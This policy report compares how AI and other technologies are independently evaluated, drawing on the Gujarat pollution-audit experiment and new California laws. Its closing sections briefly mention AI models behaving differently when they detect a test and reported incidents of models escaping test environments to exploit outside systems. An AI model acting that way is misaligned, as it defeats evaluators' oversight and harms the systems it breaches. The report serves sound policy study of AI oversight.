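New York's legal duties will be clearer but less closely tied to the tests. Eight days after the centre's launch, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce state AI laws and investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The duties that take effect in January are mainly to publish and report, so a company whose model does badly in the centre's tests would not necessarily be breaking the law. But if the results contradicted the company's safety framework, James's investigators could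 ask about that specific discrepancy.

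## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards work

In most of the cases, an organisation with a stake in the result controlled an important part of the test. This was usually a company but sometimes a government department.

| Case | Who paid | Who wrote the method | Who ran the test | Could the tested companies change or block the report? | Were failures published by name? | What rules followed |
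|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance trial, Australia | Federal government | Consortium led by ACCS, a certifier | The same consortium | Yes, each had to agree to the report on its product | Some, but two poor performers were left unnamed | Guidance on an age limit already in law |
| Age estimation tests, United States | Federal government | NIST | NIST | No known right to | Yes | None directly |
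| Police facial recognition, Britain | Home Office and police | National Physical Laboratory | National Physical Laboratory | No known right to, but the Home Office could delay it | Yes, in one case over a year late | Promised safeguards and a watchdog |
| Supermarket facial recognition, New Zealand | The retailer | The retailer and its evaluator | Store staff and the evaluator | The retailer could comment on the regulator's report | Yes, by the regulator | A biometric code already in preparation |
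| Lane-keeping tests, UN Regulation 157 | Governments and carmakers | Largely Japan's carmakers | Manufacturers | Manufacturers supply the results | No | The regulation itself |
| GATEway pods, Britain | Government and consortium | Consortium | Consortium | Yes, the consortium wrote it | Incidents, but not takeovers | A revised code of practice |
| AILuminate chatbot grades | Members and sponsors | Working group with developers' staff | MLCommons | Developers could keep results out | Yes, for those that took part | None |
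| American AI institute | Federal government | Its staff | Its staff | Terms undisclosed | Rarely | A voluntary, unpublished framework |
| British AI institute | British government | Its staff | Its staff | The institute controls its reports | Often anonymous | Technical guidance |

China's vehicle pilot and Singapore's assurance pilot have no row because neither aimed to publish a verdict on a technology.

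Public evaluators were not consistently more open than industry ones. MLCommons, an industry consortium, names most of the chatbots that do badly, while both AI institutes often withhold names or results.

The source of funding also mattered less than control over publication. Australia's government paid for a trial in which providers could in effect block reports on their own products. Foodstuffs paid for its own evaluation in New Zealand, but a regulator still published the faults.

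The driving regulation is the only case in the table that makes approval depend on passing a test, and there the manufacturer runs the simulations. In the other cases, a bad result had consequences only if a minister, a police force or a company chose to act on it.

The table cannot show whether industry control makes results more favourable. The cases differ in technology, country and purpose, and nobody ran the same trial twice under different evaluators.

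### What the usual safeguards achieved

Disclosure was the easiest safeguard to apply and changed the least. Australia's register listed the trade association director's post, but he stayed on the project board with the same incentives.

Publishing raw data did more, because it let outsiders check the Australian trial's findings. But this only works if somebody has the time and skill to check. JAMA's driver model had been law for four years before researchers tested it on near-crashes.

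New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner used legal powers to find specific faults in the stores, but the inquiry began too late to fill the gaps in their records.

A second evaluator was useful too. The Cambridge researchers and the National Physical Laboratory disagreed about bias in Essex Police's software, and the force learned from this how uncertain the findings were.

These are single examples, and each could have other explanations. Better evidence comes from another field, where researchers deliberately changed who chose and paid the evaluators.

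### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative to this arrangement.

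The old system already had some reasonable safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for false reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

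The researchers worked with the Board and included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
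- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors there did not know this would happen, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under the two sets of incentives.

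Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Duflo and colleagues write in a research summary that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% exceeded it.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same firms reported more truthfully when the factory did not choose and pay them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it was not the result of honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

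Pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the Board reserved its harshest penalties, which could include disconnecting a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

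### How far the result carries over

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They do have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work without random assignment.

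Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation alone is not enough. Its auditors were certified and faced limits on repeat work and the threat of expulsion, yet nearly three in ten audits were false. AI evaluators with public reputations may be much less likely to commit fraud on that scale, but they have the same conflict of interest.

The experiment addressed only one kind of conflict of interest, though. An auditor assigned at random can't win repeat business by being lenient, but every auditor still gains if the market for audits grows. ACCS's main conflict in Australia was its interest in a larger market, so choosing the certifier by lottery would not have removed it. A recheck by a laboratory outside the sector might have, and stored photographs would have made a recheck fairly easy.

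Rechecks are also more likely to catch a dishonest auditor who does many audits. Suppose an auditor falsifies readings at ten factories, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck. The chance that somebody rechecks at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For an AI evaluator that falsifies results for three clients, the chance would be only 49%. To raise that to 89%, a government would have to recheck about half of the evaluator's audits.

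Another limit is that the new system made no significant difference to how many plants submitted audits. Roughly three in ten submitted none in each year of the experiment. Honest auditors cannot help with companies that avoid an audit, and AI companies can avoid most tests of their models before release because those tests are voluntary.

### Proposals for independent AI auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a policy memo published on 28 September 2026, is the current American proposal most like the Gujarat system. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so AI companies could no longer choose a friendly auditor. Fees from the companies that opt in would pay for the system.

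California has passed laws, but they use fewer of these safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies don't have to hire these auditors, which an analysis of an earlier draft, written for the California State Assembly, called effectively "super-auditors".

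| | Gujarat experiment | Federation's clearinghouse | SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Ran in 2009 and 2010 | Proposal | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 | Voluntary pledge by six companies |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No, they opt in | No | No |
| Who picks the auditor? | A random draw | The clearinghouse | The company | The company |
| Who pays the auditor? | A central pool | A fund from company fees | The company | The company |
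| Does anyone recheck the audits? | Yes, 20% of readings | Not in its four main recommendations | Not required | Not in the published commitments |

Under SB 813, a company may pay its assessor at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops the company from directly paying for a good report, but the assessor still has a reason to be lenient because the company can hire a different assessor next year.

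The legislature removed a stronger incentive before passing the bill. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle a case. The change gives companies less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to volunteer for an audit.

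Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI requirements. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules against financial interests that would impair an auditor's judgment, and protection for whistleblowers. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor can still audit a company while hoping to work there later.

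More may follow in California. On 18 November, Governor Newsom's office recommended compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release, but the recommendations are not yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 7 December, Washenko reported on the Assure Act, a bill that would place outside auditors inside major AI companies (*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

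The federal government has chosen a voluntary route. President Trump said of the companies that joined the White House accord in September, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

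Each company will pick its own auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. It's a good question, even though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could profit from stricter rules.

### Objections to independent auditors

One objection to assigning evaluators at random is that too few are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and measuring smoke is a routine skill. But few people can safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If only three firms can do the job, a company still has a one-in-three chance of drawing the evaluator it prefers.

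Better pay could attract more auditors over time. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat scheme than it needed, probably because it paid better than the market. The Federation also wants steady funding for new auditing firms. Until those firms exist, public institutes may have to do much of the most specialised work.

People also disagree about which evaluators to trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Assigning evaluators at random does not settle which ones should be eligible, but published standards would at least make it harder to exclude an evaluator for its opinions. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed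 a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

Companies also worry about secrecy and may not want to give deep access to an unfamiliar auditor they did not choose. Placing auditors inside the company, as the Assure Act would, keeps its secrets on its own premises. But Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they become deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating the auditors would reduce that risk, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

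Cost is a weaker objection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Twenty-five investigations of that size would use up the American institute's annual budget, but the sum is small for a leading AI company. The problem was that OpenAI gave METR the credits, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A central fund would have let them pay for the credits or choose another company's model.

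The administrative cost is also modest. California officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

The hardest objection to answer is that industry or politicians could capture the body that accredits the auditors. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, which makes the groups broader than the all-manufacturer committee behind Japan's driving tests. But the companies can probably afford to send more people to more meetings than the safety experts can.

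A federal clearinghouse would also face political pressure. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight, but whoever runs the clearinghouse would still decide which auditors qualify. Officials at the American AI institute have already had to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

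Some design choices would make capture harder. Assigning auditors by public lottery leaves less room for favouritism than relying on an official who is supposed to assign them neutrally. The government could also give the rechecks to a separate body, so that anyone who wanted to protect a company would have to influence two organisations.

If these safeguards fail, an audit system could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company could show customers and judges a weak audit instead of answering the questions it would have to answer without one.

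### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI models change much faster than most of the products in these cases. The Australian trial took about eight months, long enough for a developer to update a chatbot several times. By the time a government has commissioned a trial, chosen a consortium and published the results, people may no longer be using the models it tested.

One-off trials are therefore a poor fit, but a continuous test like NIST's for age estimation would still work, as long as every result has a version number and a date. California's decision to set criteria for evaluators also makes some sense, because a rule about an evaluator's independence goes out of date more slowly than a rule about a particular model.

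Governments cannot simply copy the openness that let outsiders correct the Australian trial, because some AI test results are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help somebody do the same, whereas nobody could do much harm with the error rates of an age check.

An audit can work without full publication, as it did in Gujarat. The auditors there sent their reports to the factories and the regulator, and pollution fell because the regulator could punish violations. An AI evaluator could similarly give its full findings to a public body with the power to act. The public version could follow the rule in SB 813, under which an organisation that redacts its annual report must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

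The danger does not justify hiding who paid for a test, how long the evaluators had, or whether the company could edit the report. By September 2026, federal agencies were being sued over the undisclosed American testing framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Similarly, factory managers in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming, so they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. Unannounced rechecks made that harder. Surprise isn't enough with a model, because the task itself can contain signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a conveniently placed password.

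AI safety testing also needs to compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use, as Australia did by surveying children after its age limit took effect. An AI evaluator could examine a random sample of a model's real work, with personal details removed, and look for behaviour that never appeared in the tests. This requires access after release, which a company could refuse under a voluntary agreement.

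The AI harms that cause the most concern are rare or have not yet happened. By contrast, factories pollute every day, and a child can try to pass an age check at any time, so evaluators can count the failures. If a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, an evaluator who observes 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such incident. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will cause about 100 of these incidents each day.

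AI evaluators can recreate dangerous situations, as carmakers do, by testing whether a model has the abilities that a disaster would require. But dangerous situations are harder to list for a general-purpose model than for a car on a motorway. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise.

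Reports of near misses can fill part of the gap. Newsom's office counted dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. None was the catastrophe people fear, but there are enough to compare companies and to see whether a new safeguard helps. A regulator would need every company to report them on the same terms, since a company that reported honestly while its competitors kept quiet would look the most dangerous.
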